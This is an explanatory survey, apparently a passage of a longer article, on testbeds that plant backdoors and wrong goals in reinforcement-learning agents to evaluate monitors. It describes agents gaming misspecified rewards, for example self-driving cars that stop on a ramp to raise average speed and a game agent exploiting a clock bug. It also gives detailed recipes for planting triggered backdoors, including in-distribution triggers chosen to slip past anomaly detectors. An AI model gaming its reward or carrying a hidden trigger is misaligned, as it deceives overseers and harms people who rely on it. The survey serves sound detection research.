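# Planted-fault testbeds for evaluating monitors of reinforcement-learning agents

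## What a planted-fault testbed is

A planted-fault testbed is a collection of trained AI agents in which somebody has deliberately made some agents faulty and kept a record of which ones. Researchers use it to grade monitors, the programs meant to find such faults. A monitor examines and scores each agent, and the researcher compares the scores with the record. Most of the agents discussed here were trained with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error.

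### An agent crossing lava

LavaWorld is a small gridworld, a board of squares on which an agent moves one step at a time. *Backdoors in DRL* (Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes it in detail. The agent starts in the top-left corner and has to reach a green goal square in the bottom-right. A line of lava squares with a single gap crosses the board, and stepping into lava kills the agent. The line and the gap move to random positions at the start of each episode (a fresh attempt).

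The agent sees only a 7-by-7 block of squares in front of it. Three numbers describe each square's contents, colour and state, so an observation has 147 numbers. The agent's three actions are go forward, turn left and turn right. Reaching the goal at step t gives a reward of 1 − 0.9 t/T, where T is the maximum number of steps in an episode. Any other outcome, such as walking into lava, gives zero. If T were 100, the reward would be 0.82 for reaching the goal at step 20 and 0.46 at step 60. The policy is the rule that turns what the agent observes into its next action. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the standard loop, in which the policy picks an action, the environment returns a new observation, and the policy picks again.

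In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with thousands or millions of adjustable constants called weights. The network starts out acting more or less at random. The training program repeatedly runs it in the environment, records its actions and the rewards that followed, and adjusts the weights to make the actions that led to more reward more probable. Ashcraft and colleagues gave each LavaWorld agent at most five million observations, paused every 100,000 to run 100 test episodes, and stopped training a clean agent once it reached the goal in 98% of them. Nobody tells the agent what lava is or why the goal matters. Training depends only on reward, so it also strengthens a policy that earns reward for a reason the designer did not have in mind.

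The network takes in 147 numbers and outputs three, one for each action. In between, it computes many other numbers, layer by layer, called activations. In one of the LavaWorld designs, the part that chooses actions has two layers of 64 activations each. Activations change at every step as the view changes, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends. If the network distinguishes "lava ahead" from "clear path", the distinction must show up somewhere in the activations. But the activations are not labeled, and working out which of them represent the distinction is a research problem.

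### Why somebody has to plant the fault

Suppose a company downloads a LavaWorld agent that a stranger trained, runs a monitor on it and gets an alarm. Its engineers test the agent for a week and notice nothing odd. The alarm may have been false, or the fault may not have appeared yet, and they can't tell which. If the monitor had raised no alarm, they would have had no way to count the faults it missed. Language models present the same difficulty. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) points out that the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown, so nobody can check an explanation against them directly.

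Even when a network keeps getting one category of input wrong, it can be hard to tell whether somebody sabotaged it or simply trained it badly. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, their report on TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran to find hidden backdoors in AI models. False alarms of this kind were a problem throughout TrojAI. The test team tried to limit them by making its models as accurate as possible, which left fewer ordinary errors for a detector to mistake for sabotage.

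Planting a fault supplies the missing labels, because the tester trains some agents with the fault and others without it, checks that the fault works, and records which agents have it. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) argued in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, using image classifiers, that searching for an implanted flaw resembles searching for an unknown bug, "except the ground truth is known". TrojAI produced 19,264 labelled models of many kinds, including 1,912 reinforcement-learning agents. About half of all the models had a backdoor. For each task, the organisers published one labelled set for developing detectors and kept others back for testing those detectors.

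The "faulty" label is more reliable than the "clean" label. Someone has planted a fault in every agent labeled faulty and confirmed that it works. An agent is labeled clean just because nobody planted a fault in it, so it can still have developed one in training. A monitor that detects such a fault will be penalized for a false alarm.

### Backdoors and wrong goals

Testers plant two families of fault. A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour that lies dormant until a trigger appears. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, define it with two conditions. Write π(· | x) for the probabilities a policy gives to its possible actions on observation x, and f(x) for the same observation with the trigger inserted. Then a backdoored policy satisfies

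π_backdoored(· | x) ≈ π_clean(· | x)

π_backdoored(· | f(x)) ≈ π_target(· | f(x))

where π_target is whatever the person who planted the backdoor wanted. The first condition keeps the fault out of sight in ordinary testing and the second makes it work. A backdoored LavaWorld agent, for instance, crosses safely in normal episodes and walks into the lava when the trigger is present.

A trigger can be a single observation, such as a patch of odd pixels, or a sequence of events spread over several steps. An in-distribution trigger is one that could occur in the agent's normal environment. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) uses lava squares arranged in a cross. Only the arrangement is rare, so a filter that looks for foreign objects won't detect it.

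The other family is the wrong goal, which needs no trigger. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a mouse that searches a maze for cheese. In training the cheese usually lies in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy goal that earns about as much reward as the intended goal of reaching the cheese. If the cheese is then moved and the mouse still runs expertly to the corner, it displays goal misgeneralization. The definition requires this expertise, so a mouse that blunders into walls in an unfamiliar maze has failed, but not through goal misgeneralization.

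Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that standard training can leave such a goal in place. In their setting, a policy passes as good enough if its average reward is within a set tolerance of the best possible. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, some policy that chases the corner everywhere will pass if the share of training mazes in which the two goals call for different behaviour is no larger than that tolerance. For example, if the cheese is elsewhere in one maze in a hundred, ignoring it lowers average reward by at most 0.01. The theorem does not establish how often real training produces such a policy.

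A tester can plant a wrong goal by arranging the training mazes in this way. A more direct method is to misspecify the reward, so that it differs from what the designer wants. For example, the tester could reward the mouse for reaching the corner, regardless of where the cheese is. Training that works correctly will then teach the mouse to go to the corner.

The two families present different problems for a monitor. A backdoored agent switches between two ways of behaving, and a monitor can look for that switch. A corner-seeking mouse behaves the same way in every maze, including those where it looks well trained, so there may be no abnormal moment to detect.

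### What monitors decide, and what they read

Model-level detection aims to determine whether a given agent contains a fault. TrojAI concentrated on this because many organisations buy or download models they did not train and want to know whether they are faulty before deploying them. Run-time detection aims to determine whether a fault is active while the agent is acting. Vyas and colleagues suggest, for example, that a run-time alarm in a self-driving car could hand control to a human.

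A model-level detector has to find a backdoor that is probably dormant during the examination, since the examiner does not know the trigger. A run-time monitor's input includes the trigger when the backdoor activates, but an alarm is of little use if it comes after the agent has entered the lava. Detectors are scored on how many agents they classify correctly, and monitors on how many episodes or steps, so a percentage from one task is a poor guide to performance on the other.

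Monitors differ, too, in what they have access to. An internals-based monitor reads activations, weights or gradients, which measure how much an output would shift if some number in the network shifted slightly. A behaviour-based monitor has only the observations, actions and rewards, roughly what a bystander could write down. Either kind can serve either task. Several TrojAI teams looked for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model at all, which is internals-based and model-level. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) takes the behavioural route to a similar verdict: its method searches for a sequence of moves by an opponent that makes the suspect agent play badly. At run time, Vyas and colleagues feed a policy network's activations to a classifier trained only on clean episodes. Yu and colleagues compare the probabilities a policy gives its actions with the averages from clean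 runs, and treat a large drift as a warning. (A bystander would see only the action chosen, so theirs is a slightly privileged behavioural monitor, though it still uses nothing from inside the network.)

The argument for reading an agent's internals is that a fault has to exist in the network before it can appear in behavior. Vyas and colleagues found some support for this in a backdoored agent, whose activations differed measurably between episodes with the trigger and episodes with the goal in view, even though the trigger consisted of ordinary lava. This result comes from one agent in one gridworld, and it doesn't show how much better a monitor that reads activations would do than one that only watches the agent move.

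### Scoring a monitor on ten agents

Take ten invented agents, four with a planted fault and six without. A monitor gives each a suspicion score between 0 and 1.

| Agent | Score | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | faulty |
| B | 0.90 | faulty |
| C | 0.80 | clean |
| D | 0.70 | faulty |
| E | 0.55 | clean |
| F | 0.40 | clean |
| G | 0.35 | faulty |
| H | 0.30 | clean |
| I | 0.20 | clean |
| J | 0.10 | clean |

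If the monitor raises an alarm at any score above 0.5, it flags agents A to E. The true-positive rate is the share of faulty agents it flags, here three of four, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of clean agents it flags, two of six, or 33%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, three of five, or 60%.

All three measures depend on the alarm threshold. If it is raised to 0.85, the monitor flags only A and B, so it has no false alarms and perfect precision but misses half the faulty agents. At 0.25, it catches all four faulty agents but also flags four of the six clean ones.

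ROC-AUC does not depend on where the line is drawn. It is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty agent scores above a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The name is short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the line moves. Four faulty and six clean agents make 24 pairs. A and B each outscore all six clean agents, D outscores five and G three, so the faulty agent scores higher in 20 of the 24 pairs, for a ROC-AUC of 0.83.

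TrojAI first scored detectors with cross-entropy and later switched to ROC-AUC. Cross-entropy punishes confident mistakes severely. If a detector gives a clean model a 0.9 probability of being faulty, the penalty is about 2.3; at 0.999 it is about 6.9, and at 1 it is infinite. Reese and colleagues recount that teams spent a good deal of effort adjusting their stated probabilities, and learned to clip them short of 0 and 1. These adjustments did not make a detector better at distinguishing faulty models from clean ones, which is what ROC-AUC measures.

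On a small set, a single agent's score can change ROC-AUC a lot. If agent G had scored 0.05 instead of 0.35, the ROC-AUC would have dropped from 0.83 to 0.71. ROC-AUC also takes no account of how common faults are. Suppose the same monitor, with the threshold back at 0.5, is run on 1,000 agents of which only four are faulty. If its rates hold, it catches three of the four and flags 332 of the 996 clean agents, so fewer than one in a hundred alarms is correct. The expected ROC-AUC is still 0.83. Testbeds commonly make about half their agents faulty, which makes measurement easier but gives a much higher precision than the same monitor would have where faults are rare.

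### From planted faults to natural ones

Correcting for rarity is simple arithmetic if the monitor catches natural faults at the same rate as planted ones, but it may not. Natural faults arise without anyone choosing a trigger or checking that it works. Reese and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to associate cows with grassy backgrounds, a shortcut that an attacker could exploit much like a planted backdoor. Casper and colleagues note that trojans tend to be especially strongly learned associations, which might make them easier to find than a half-learned shortcut like that one. They warn against treating trojan discovery as a perfect or sufficient measure of a tool. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), which built on their benchmark, concedes that not all real bugs will resemble trojans and defends the exercise as "a basic sanity check".

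A recent result from language models suggests that the gap between planted and unplanted faults could be wide. Karvonen and colleagues took three activation-reading tools that had helped investigators uncover planted quirks and tested them on behaviours that nobody had planted. None did better than reading the transcript. The task also changed, from uncovering a hidden quirk to predicting whether an edit to the prompt would alter the model's behaviour, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of planting. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that a monitor that scores well on planted faults will also catch unplanted ones.

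## How backdoors are planted in agents

How closely a planted backdoor resembles a natural fault depends partly on how the tester plants it. The tester usually builds a second version of the training environment, in which the trigger appears and a different behaviour earns the reward, and trains the agent in both versions at once. The agent learns the backdoor through ordinary reinforcement learning, just as it learns its other skills, and the tester does not alter the finished network.

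### The poisoned environment

Ashcraft and colleagues describe the clean environment as a list of seven items:

E = (S, A, P, R, Ω, O, γ)

S is the set of states the world can be in, and A is the set of actions. P gives the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and R gives the reward. Because the agent sees only part of the world, the list also needs Ω, the set of observations it could receive, and O, the probability of each observation given the state and the last action. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The poisoned environment is an altered copy:

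Ē = (S̄, A, P̄, R̄, Ω̄, Ō, γ)

A bar marks anything the tester may change. The actions stay the same because a single network has to act in both versions of the environment. The most important changes are to the observations and the reward. Ω̄ can include observations that never occur in the clean environment, which serve as triggers, and R̄ rewards the behaviour the tester wants to plant. Ashcraft and colleagues found that their backdoors commonly altered the observations, whereas a changed reward "seems to be mandatory".

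A backdoor develops only if training rewards a different behaviour in some environments and the agent can observe which ones they are. Suppose the tester shows the trigger in two of ten training environments but leaves the reward unchanged. Reaching the goal still earns a reward and lava still earns none, so the agent learns to ignore the trigger. If the tester instead changes the reward in those two environments but shows no trigger, the agent can't distinguish them from the other eight. Heading for the goal is rewarded in those eight, so the agent heads for the goal in all ten.

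With both changes in place, training pushes the policy π towards a high value of, roughly,

0.8 J(π, E) + 0.2 J(π, Ē)

where J is the average total reward and a fifth of the training takes place in poisoned copies. If the trigger is visible from the first step and never occurs in clean episodes, no observation belongs to both versions. What the policy does in one version then has no effect on what it earns in the other. The best policy for the mixture behaves like the best clean policy when the trigger is absent and like the best poisoned policy when it is present, which is what it means to have a backdoor. The weights 0.8 and 0.2 don't alter that optimum, but they do affect whether training finds it. Ashcraft and Karra (2021), in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, treated the problem as multitask learning, in which one network learns two tasks.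 They found that the balance between the tasks was often critical, and that 10% to 20% triggered data often worked.

### LavaWorld with numbers

In the settings that Ashcraft and colleagues list for LavaWorld, an episode lasts at most 250 steps, so T = 250. The clean reward of 1 − 0.9 t/T therefore falls from 0.93 at step 20 to about 0.10 just before time runs out. In a poisoned environment, entering any lava square earns a positive reward and reaching the goal earns nothing. (The formula printed for the poisoned reward doesn't match this description: it leaves lava at zero and pays a little for the goal. The behaviour of the trained agents fits the description.)

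The trigger is a change to the numbers the agent receives. A program intercepts each observation and either adds a constant to all 147 numbers or multiplies them all by a constant. The researchers drew the constant for each agent at random, from 20 to 200 for addition and from 10 to 24 for multiplication. The program takes each result modulo 256 to keep it from growing too large. If the program adds 100, a 0 becomes 100 and a 9 becomes 109. The changed numbers still encode the layout of the board, which the agent needs because it now has to find lava.

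The agent trained in ten parallel environments, eight clean and two poisoned, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can shift the policy. A clean agent only had to reach the goal often enough, while a backdoored agent had to reach it in more than 98% of clean episodes and enter lava in more than 95% of poisoned ones.

The analysis covers 119 backdoored agents and 119 clean ones. Some agents use a convolutional network, which scans the view with small filters, and the rest use a fully connected network. Without the trigger, backdoored agents reached the goal in 99% of episodes if they were convolutional and 98% if they were fully connected, while clean agents of both designs reached it in 98%. With the trigger, backdoored agents of both designs entered lava 98% of the time.

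The convolutional agents also reached their targets quickly, with an average reward of 0.92 in clean episodes and 0.95 in poisoned ones. If the rewards for reaching the lava and the goal are on the same scale, those averages correspond to about 20 steps to the goal and fewer than a dozen to the lava, which is usually closer. The triggered agent therefore still navigates competently, but to the lava instead of the goal.

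### Triggers that could occur naturally

Rearranging the board cannot produce LavaWorld's trigger. An attacker would have to alter the data between the agent's sensor and its network, and Ashcraft and colleagues consider that kind of access unrealistic for most systems. They call such a trigger out-of-distribution. An in-distribution trigger already belongs to the set of observations, which Ashcraft and Karra write as Ω, so the tester can make a rare observation common during training and change the reward for it without adding new observations to the set.

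Each kind of trigger has a drawback for the attacker. Networks learn out-of-distribution triggers easily, and a buyer is unlikely to find one by accident, but the attacker may never be able to present it in the field. An attacker can use an in-distribution trigger without access to the agent's inputs, but it can appear by chance during the buyer's tests and expose the backdoor. Ashcraft and Karra suggested that in-distribution triggers would be harder to detect, because methods for finding triggers usually look for anomalies, but they ran no detectors to test this.

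Randomized LavaWorld adds an in-distribution trigger to the lava task. Ten lava squares are scattered at random over an 11-by-11 grid, and the main trigger is five lava squares in the shape of a plus, which random scattering rarely produces. The planted behaviour is also more specific than in LavaWorld, because the agent earns the poisoned reward only by entering a square in the plus.

This trigger complicates scoring because an agent can sometimes reach the goal without seeing the cross, even though the tester places it in or near the agent's view. In that case, crossing safely is the correct response. Ashcraft and colleagues therefore tracked whether each agent had seen the cross and scored the episode accordingly. Clean agents counted as successful in 23% to 25% of poisoned episodes, presumably because they often reached the goal without seeing the cross.

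Training also took more care. The researchers first trained the agent only on clean episodes, on a 7-by-7 grid with five lava squares. Once its mean reward reached 0.8, they moved it to the full grid and the eight-to-two mixture. The backdoored agents they chose to analyze reached the goal in 100% of clean episodes and responded correctly in 93% of poisoned ones, but most of the agents they trained on this task did not perform that well.

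### A backdoor that needs memory

In Colorful Memory, the agent starts in a room that contains either a key or a ball. It then walks down a corridor that ends with a key and a ball in opposite corners, and it earns its reward by going to the object that matches the one in the room. By then the first object is out of sight, so a network that uses only the current observation can't solve the task. Ashcraft and colleagues therefore added gated recurrent units, which carry information from one step to the next.

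The trigger is a sequence of wall colours that the tester chooses. Each wall square takes one of six colours at random in every episode. The End Trigger uses nine squares at the far end of the corridor, which gives 6⁹ = 10,077,696 possible patterns. The Room Trigger uses three squares beside the starting position, which gives 6³ = 216. A third option requires both patterns together. The poisoned reward trains the agent to pick the wrong object when the trigger is present.

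If every pattern is equally likely, a given Room Trigger has a 37% chance of appearing at least once in 100 ordinary test episodes. For a nine-square pattern, the chance is about 1 in 100,000 over the same number of episodes. The Room Trigger is also visible at the start, long before the agent chooses between the objects, so the agent has to carry the trigger's effect along the corridor. An internals-based monitor might find some trace of that effect in the corridor, while the agent's movements still look normal.

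With early versions of the backdoor, agents often picked the wrong object when the walls merely resembled the trigger. The researchers therefore added a third type of training environment, in which they changed a few squares of the trigger pattern and kept the ordinary reward. Of the ten parallel environments, four were then clean, four had the altered pattern and two were poisoned. Training took hundreds of millions of observations, compared with at most five million in LavaWorld. For the analysis, the researchers kept 24 backdoored agents and 24 clean ones, all with a 100% success rate. Clean agents shown the trigger picked the wrong object in only 2% to 5% of episodes.

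### A backdoor in continuous motion

The fourth environment, Modified Safety Gymnasium, replaces the grid with simulated physics. A three-wheeled car has to reach a green circle without touching a red one, while teal blocks wander around it. The car senses distances in every direction with simulated LiDAR, a laser rangefinder. Besides a bonus for reaching green and a penalty for touching red, it receives a reward at every step:

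(progress towards green) − ½ α (progress towards red)

where α is zero when the red circle is at least one unit of distance away and rises to 1 at contact. Suppose the car moves 0.1 closer to green. If red is two units away, it earns 0.1. If red is 0.4 away, then α = 0.6, and moving 0.1 closer to red at the same time costs 0.03, leaving 0.07. The poisoned reward swaps the two circles, so the car learns to drive to red and steer clear of green.

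The trigger is two of the teal blocks keeping fixed positions relative to the car as it moves, for example one on each side. This arrangement could arise by chance in any single observation, but blocks that wander would almost certainly not hold it over a long sequence. Ashcraft and colleagues used a network that received one observation at a time, and they leave open whether the trigger would count as in-distribution for a network that receives several steps at once.

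The backdoor was easy to plant. Across 80 agents, half of them backdoored, the backdoored cars reached the green circle in 98% of clean episodes and the red circle in 98% of poisoned episodes. Clean cars drove to the red circle in 3% or 4% of poisoned episodes. The backdoor was probably easy to plant partly because the escorting blocks hold the same few LiDAR readings nearly constant. Ashcraft and colleagues observe that this has much the same effect as overwriting those readings by hand.

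### The agents that don't make the cut

The figures above for the first three environments describe agents that the researchers selected because they had learned both behaviours. Ashcraft and colleagues also counted how many agents reached 95% success across a wider set of training runs, which included additional settings and triggers.

| Environment | Clean agents, ordinary task | Backdoored agents, ordinary task | Backdoored agents, planted behaviour |
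|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld | 415 of 450 (92%) | 419 of 450 (93%) | 242 of 450 (54%) |
| Randomized LavaWorld | 496 of 496 (100%) | 622 of 741 (84%) | 99 of 741 (13%) |
| Colorful Memory | 90 of 180 (50%) | 310 of 360 (86%) | 242 of 360 (67%) |
| Modified Safety Gymnasium | 240 of 240 (100%) | 240 of 240 (100%) | 239 of 240 (99.6%) |

The table only partly supports the idea that in-distribution triggers are harder to learn. The cross of lava was by far the hardest trigger to learn, but the escorting blocks were easier than LavaWorld's out-of-distribution trigger. The environments also differ in their networks and training algorithms, so the triggers alone can't explain the results. In Colorful Memory, backdoored agents learned the ordinary task more often than clean agents did. Ashcraft and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that the extra training needed for the backdoor may have helped.

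Testbed builders must decide which of these agents count as faulty. In *The TrojAI Software Framework*, Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley (2020) presented tools for producing trojaned models in bulk, including agents trained in a configurable poisoned environment. They wanted a trojaned agent to perform well in both clean and triggered environments. Their software could not define "well" for every task, so whoever writes the training procedure sets the threshold. Ashcraft and colleagues required backdoored agents in their analyses to have a success rate on the planted behaviour of more than 95% in LavaWorld, at least 90% in Randomized LavaWorld and 100% in Colorful Memory. They applied no such filter in Modified Safety Gymnasium, where nearly every agent would have passed.

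The filter makes the labels trustworthy, but it also removes ambiguous cases. In Randomized LavaWorld, at least 523 agents met the 95% standard on the ordinary task but not on the backdoor. Some may have learned nothing from the poisoned episodes. Others may enter the cross half the time, or only from certain directions. Agents that partly learned the backdoor would be poor examples of one, but they might resemble agents with a half-learned natural fault. Casper and colleagues remark that trojans tend to be strongly learned, but this is partly because researchers select the ones that are.

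TrojAI's detection rounds later used agents from three of these environments. The *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, a public dataset from the US standards institute NIST, includes the training set of Randomized LavaWorld agents.

### Earlier backdoors, 2019 to 2021

Training agents in a mixture of clean and poisoned environments goes back to 2019, when Yang, Iyer and colleagues (*Design of Intentional Backdoors in Sequential Models*) trained an agent with memory to cross a grid full of holes. The agent normally went to the top-right corner. If a coloured patch appeared in its view for a single step, it headed for the top-left corner instead, and kept going there long after the patch had gone. In the poisoned episodes, the patch appeared at a random moment, and from then on the agent was rewarded for reaching the attacker's goal instead of the user's.

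That backdoor could activate without its trigger patch. On an empty 23-by-23 grid not used in training, the agent went to the attacker's corner every time. Yang and colleagues traced the change of destination to a few memory cells, whose values jumped when the patch appeared and stayed shifted afterwards. When they changed such values by hand, the agent switched destination but still avoided holes. They proposed monitoring these cells as a defence, but warned that a clean agent making a long detour might show the same pattern.

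Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, planted backdoors in agents that played six Atari games. The trigger was a 3-by-3-pixel patch in the top-left corner, and in the main version of the attack the planted behaviour was one fixed action. Whenever the patch was present during training, the target action earned +1 and any other action earned −1. The penalty matters because the algorithm strengthens an action according to how much better it does than the average action in the same situation. If every action earned +1, the network would learn only that the patch predicts a reward.

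Poisoning 20,000 of the 80 million training observations, or 0.025%, was enough to plant the backdoor. Triggered agents chose the target action 99% to 100% of the time. In Breakout, an agent with this backdoor lost a life after about 24 consecutive observations containing the patch, whereas a normal agent shown the same patch lasted about 723. An attacker who could alter observations and rewards during training, but could not override the agent's actions, did almost as well. In another version, the attacker rewarded random actions whenever the patch was present, so the triggered agent behaved erratically.

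Kiourti and colleagues also tried defences designed for image classifiers. One sorts a network's last-layer activations into two groups, assuming that triggered inputs will form a separate group. It failed, even when the researchers raised the share of poisoned inputs to 10%. With three groups, the triggered inputs separated, but the researchers could recognise the right group only because they knew which inputs they had poisoned. Another defence, which tries to reconstruct the trigger, found something close to the real patch for the fixed-action backdoor but failed to find it for the random-action one.

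In both of these projects the attacker placed the trigger directly in the agent's observation. In *BACKDOORL*, Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) instead used another player's behaviour as the trigger. Their agents competed in simulated races, blocking games and sumo, and the trigger was the opponent briefly standing still. First they trained a policy to lose quickly by reversing the game's reward and adding a penalty for every step. Next they scripted an agent to play a normal winning policy until it met the trigger and the losing policy afterwards. Finally they trained a single network with a memory to imitate recordings of the scripted agent, so the altered reward influenced this network only through those recordings.

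The effect was weaker than that of the Atari backdoors. The trigger lowered the agent's win rate by 17 to 37 percentage points, depending on the game. The win rate fell most in a race between humanoid figures, from 47.1% to 9.9%, but the loss rate also fell, from 52.2% to 20.8%, because the triggered agent mostly tied. Whether a tester would judge this backdoor a success therefore depends on whether they measure wins or losses.

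In the same year, Ashcraft and Karra introduced in-distribution triggers with an earlier version of the lava task. The trigger was a short line of lava that formed a cross or a T with the main barrier. An agent trained on 40 million observations reached the goal in 97 of 100 clean tests and went to the pattern in 94 of 100 triggered tests. They also planted a backdoor in one of four pursuers in a game where the pursuers try to surround a fleeing target. They retrained a clean pursuer with a reward for being one step away from completing the encirclement and a penalty for completing it. The retrained agent kept coming close and then failing to finish. The pursuers create the trigger themselves by playing well, so no attacker has to be present.

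### Kinds of fault added since 2025

More recent attacks add faults that the standard recipe doesn't produce. The most important for the theory leaves the reward function alone. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) considers a malicious simulator that can't read or change the victim's rewards. If the trigger appears and the agent chooses anything but the target action, the simulator replaces the agent's next few actions with random ones. Random actions do badly in almost any task worth training for, so the agent earns more by choosing the target action. In the notation above, the attacker changes P̄ but not R. The reward formula is therefore not strictly mandatory, as Ashcraft and colleagues had supposed. An attack does have to change how much the agent earns by ignoring the trigger.

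In three simulated control tasks, these agents chose the target action, or something very close to it, in 92% to 98% of triggered situations. Rathbun and colleagues then moved backdoored policies onto real robots. One wheeled robot normally crossed an intersection without hitting another robot, but accelerated into a collision when the trigger was in view. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) also describes an attack on a real robot, the small wheeled TurtleBot3, using printed triggers. The attacker could alter only part of what the robot sensed, whereas in most gridworld testbeds the tester controls the whole observation.

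Other attacks target different types of agent or plant the backdoor by a different route. *PNAct* (2025) extends backdoors to safe reinforcement learning, in which an agent must respect safety limits as well as earn reward. *Plan2Cleanse* describes a 2025 supply-chain attack that plants a backdoor through legitimate interactions with externally supplied agents or environment components. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025), the attacker edits the weights of a clean policy after training, so the agent has never experienced a poisoned episode. Including such an agent in a testbed would help to show whether a detector responds to the backdoor itself or to a side effect of training on two tasks at once.

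## How wrong goals are planted in gridworld and Atari agents

A tester can plant a wrong goal by misspecifying the reward, or by keeping the correct reward and training the agent only in situations where pursuing a proxy goal earns just as much reward. Neither method needs a poisoned copy of the environment. Either way, the tester controls which behavior is rewarded in training but still has to find out which goal the agent learned.

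### Paying for the wrong thing

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on flawed rewards in four environments. In a traffic simulator, the agent sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers, on a highway with either a merging ramp or a bottleneck. In a COVID simulator based on data from Austin, Texas, the agent sees each day's test results and raises, lowers or keeps the level of social-distancing rules. In a glucose simulator, it decides every five minutes how much insulin to give a diabetic patient. In the Atari game Riverraid, it sees the pixels on the screen and flies a plane over a river.

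For each environment, the researchers wrote a true reward, which represents what the designer wants, and trained agents on one or more proxy rewards. They sorted the nine proxies into three kinds. In misweighting, the proxy measures the right things but gets their relative importance wrong. In an ontological error, it uses the wrong quantity to capture the same idea, such as average speed instead of journey time. In a scope error, it covers only part of the area or period that matters, such as speed on the highway but not on local streets.

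| Environment | Flaw in the proxy reward | Kind | True reward fell? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed replaces commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too small a penalty for illness | Misweighting | No | No |
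| COVID | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Smooth flying counts too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk replaces cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

Four of the nine flawed rewards caused no visible damage, so a tester cannot assume that planting a wrong reward will produce a faulty agent.

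The damage depended on how capable the agent was. Pan and colleagues varied the number of weights in their networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. Larger networks tended to earn more proxy reward and less true reward. True reward also fell when the traffic agent could choose its acceleration more finely, while its proxy reward stayed about the same. In the COVID simulator, more testing gave the agent a better view of the epidemic but slightly lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that undervalues smooth flying eventually lowered the true reward too, although that proxy is listed as harmless in the table.

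### Sudden shifts in behaviour

In four cases the true reward dropped sharply once the network passed a certain size, because the agent had switched to a different strategy. Pan and colleagues call these changes phase transitions. The clearest one was at the highway ramp, where the proxy reward was average speed. Agents with smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly, while agents with larger networks stopped the self-driving cars on the ramp so that they never merged.

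An example with invented numbers shows why stopping on the ramp raises the proxy reward. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, all 21 cars travel at 25 metres per second. If it stops, the other 20 continue at 30 metres per second, and the average over all 21 is 28.6. The proxy reward, average speed, is higher when the ramp car stops, even though its passengers never arrive. A tester who looked only at the smaller networks would have had little warning of the drop in true reward that came with larger ones.

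The other cases are harder to call faults. In the COVID simulator, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Its policy is worse only if political consequences count, since the public would face strict rules while few people were visibly ill. In the glucose simulator, larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues scored this as a failure because they took the true reward to be the patient's expected cost. They priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 units, but the larger network's treatment still cost more overall. A patient who could afford the insulin might still prefer the policy they scored as a failure.

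The opposite surprise occurred in Riverraid, where the proxy rewarded a "pacifist run", in which the plane survives as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks shot less but survived much longer, and they gained points by passing checkpoints, so the true reward rose. Some agents also exploited a bug that holds the plane still at the start of a level while the game clock runs. That fault was unplanned, as was the Pong shortcut described in a later section.

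Checking the proxy against the true reward beforehand would not have predicted these results. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the two rewards early in training and again when the proxy reward peaked. It was usually lower at the peak but still strongly positive. The correlation was negative only in the ramp task that used speed in place of commute time.

### Polynomaly, a test for detectors

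Pan and colleagues turned some of these agents into a detection task called Polynomaly. A detector receives a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable, and must classify other policies as acceptable or problematic without access to the true reward. One of the researchers labelled the policies by comparing their true rewards, and the team excluded any that seemed ambiguous, leaving 74 policies, 38 of them problematic.

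The baseline detectors measure how differently the suspect and trusted policies would act. They run the suspect policy, pause at regular intervals, and compare the probabilities that the two policies give to each action in that situation. One of the two distance measures is the Hellinger distance, which Pan and colleagues define for action probabilities p and q as

½ Σ (√p − √q)²

The distance is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the policies never choose the same action. Suppose that on one day of the epidemic the trusted policy would raise, keep or lower restrictions with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and the suspect policy with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The distance is then about 0.33. The other measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, also grows as the probabilities move apart. The detectors are behaviour-based monitors that score the whole policy by either the mean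 or the range of these distances.

| Task | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp, misweighting | 10 (7) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Ramp, scope | 16 (9) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Ramp, speed for commute time | 23 (7) | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
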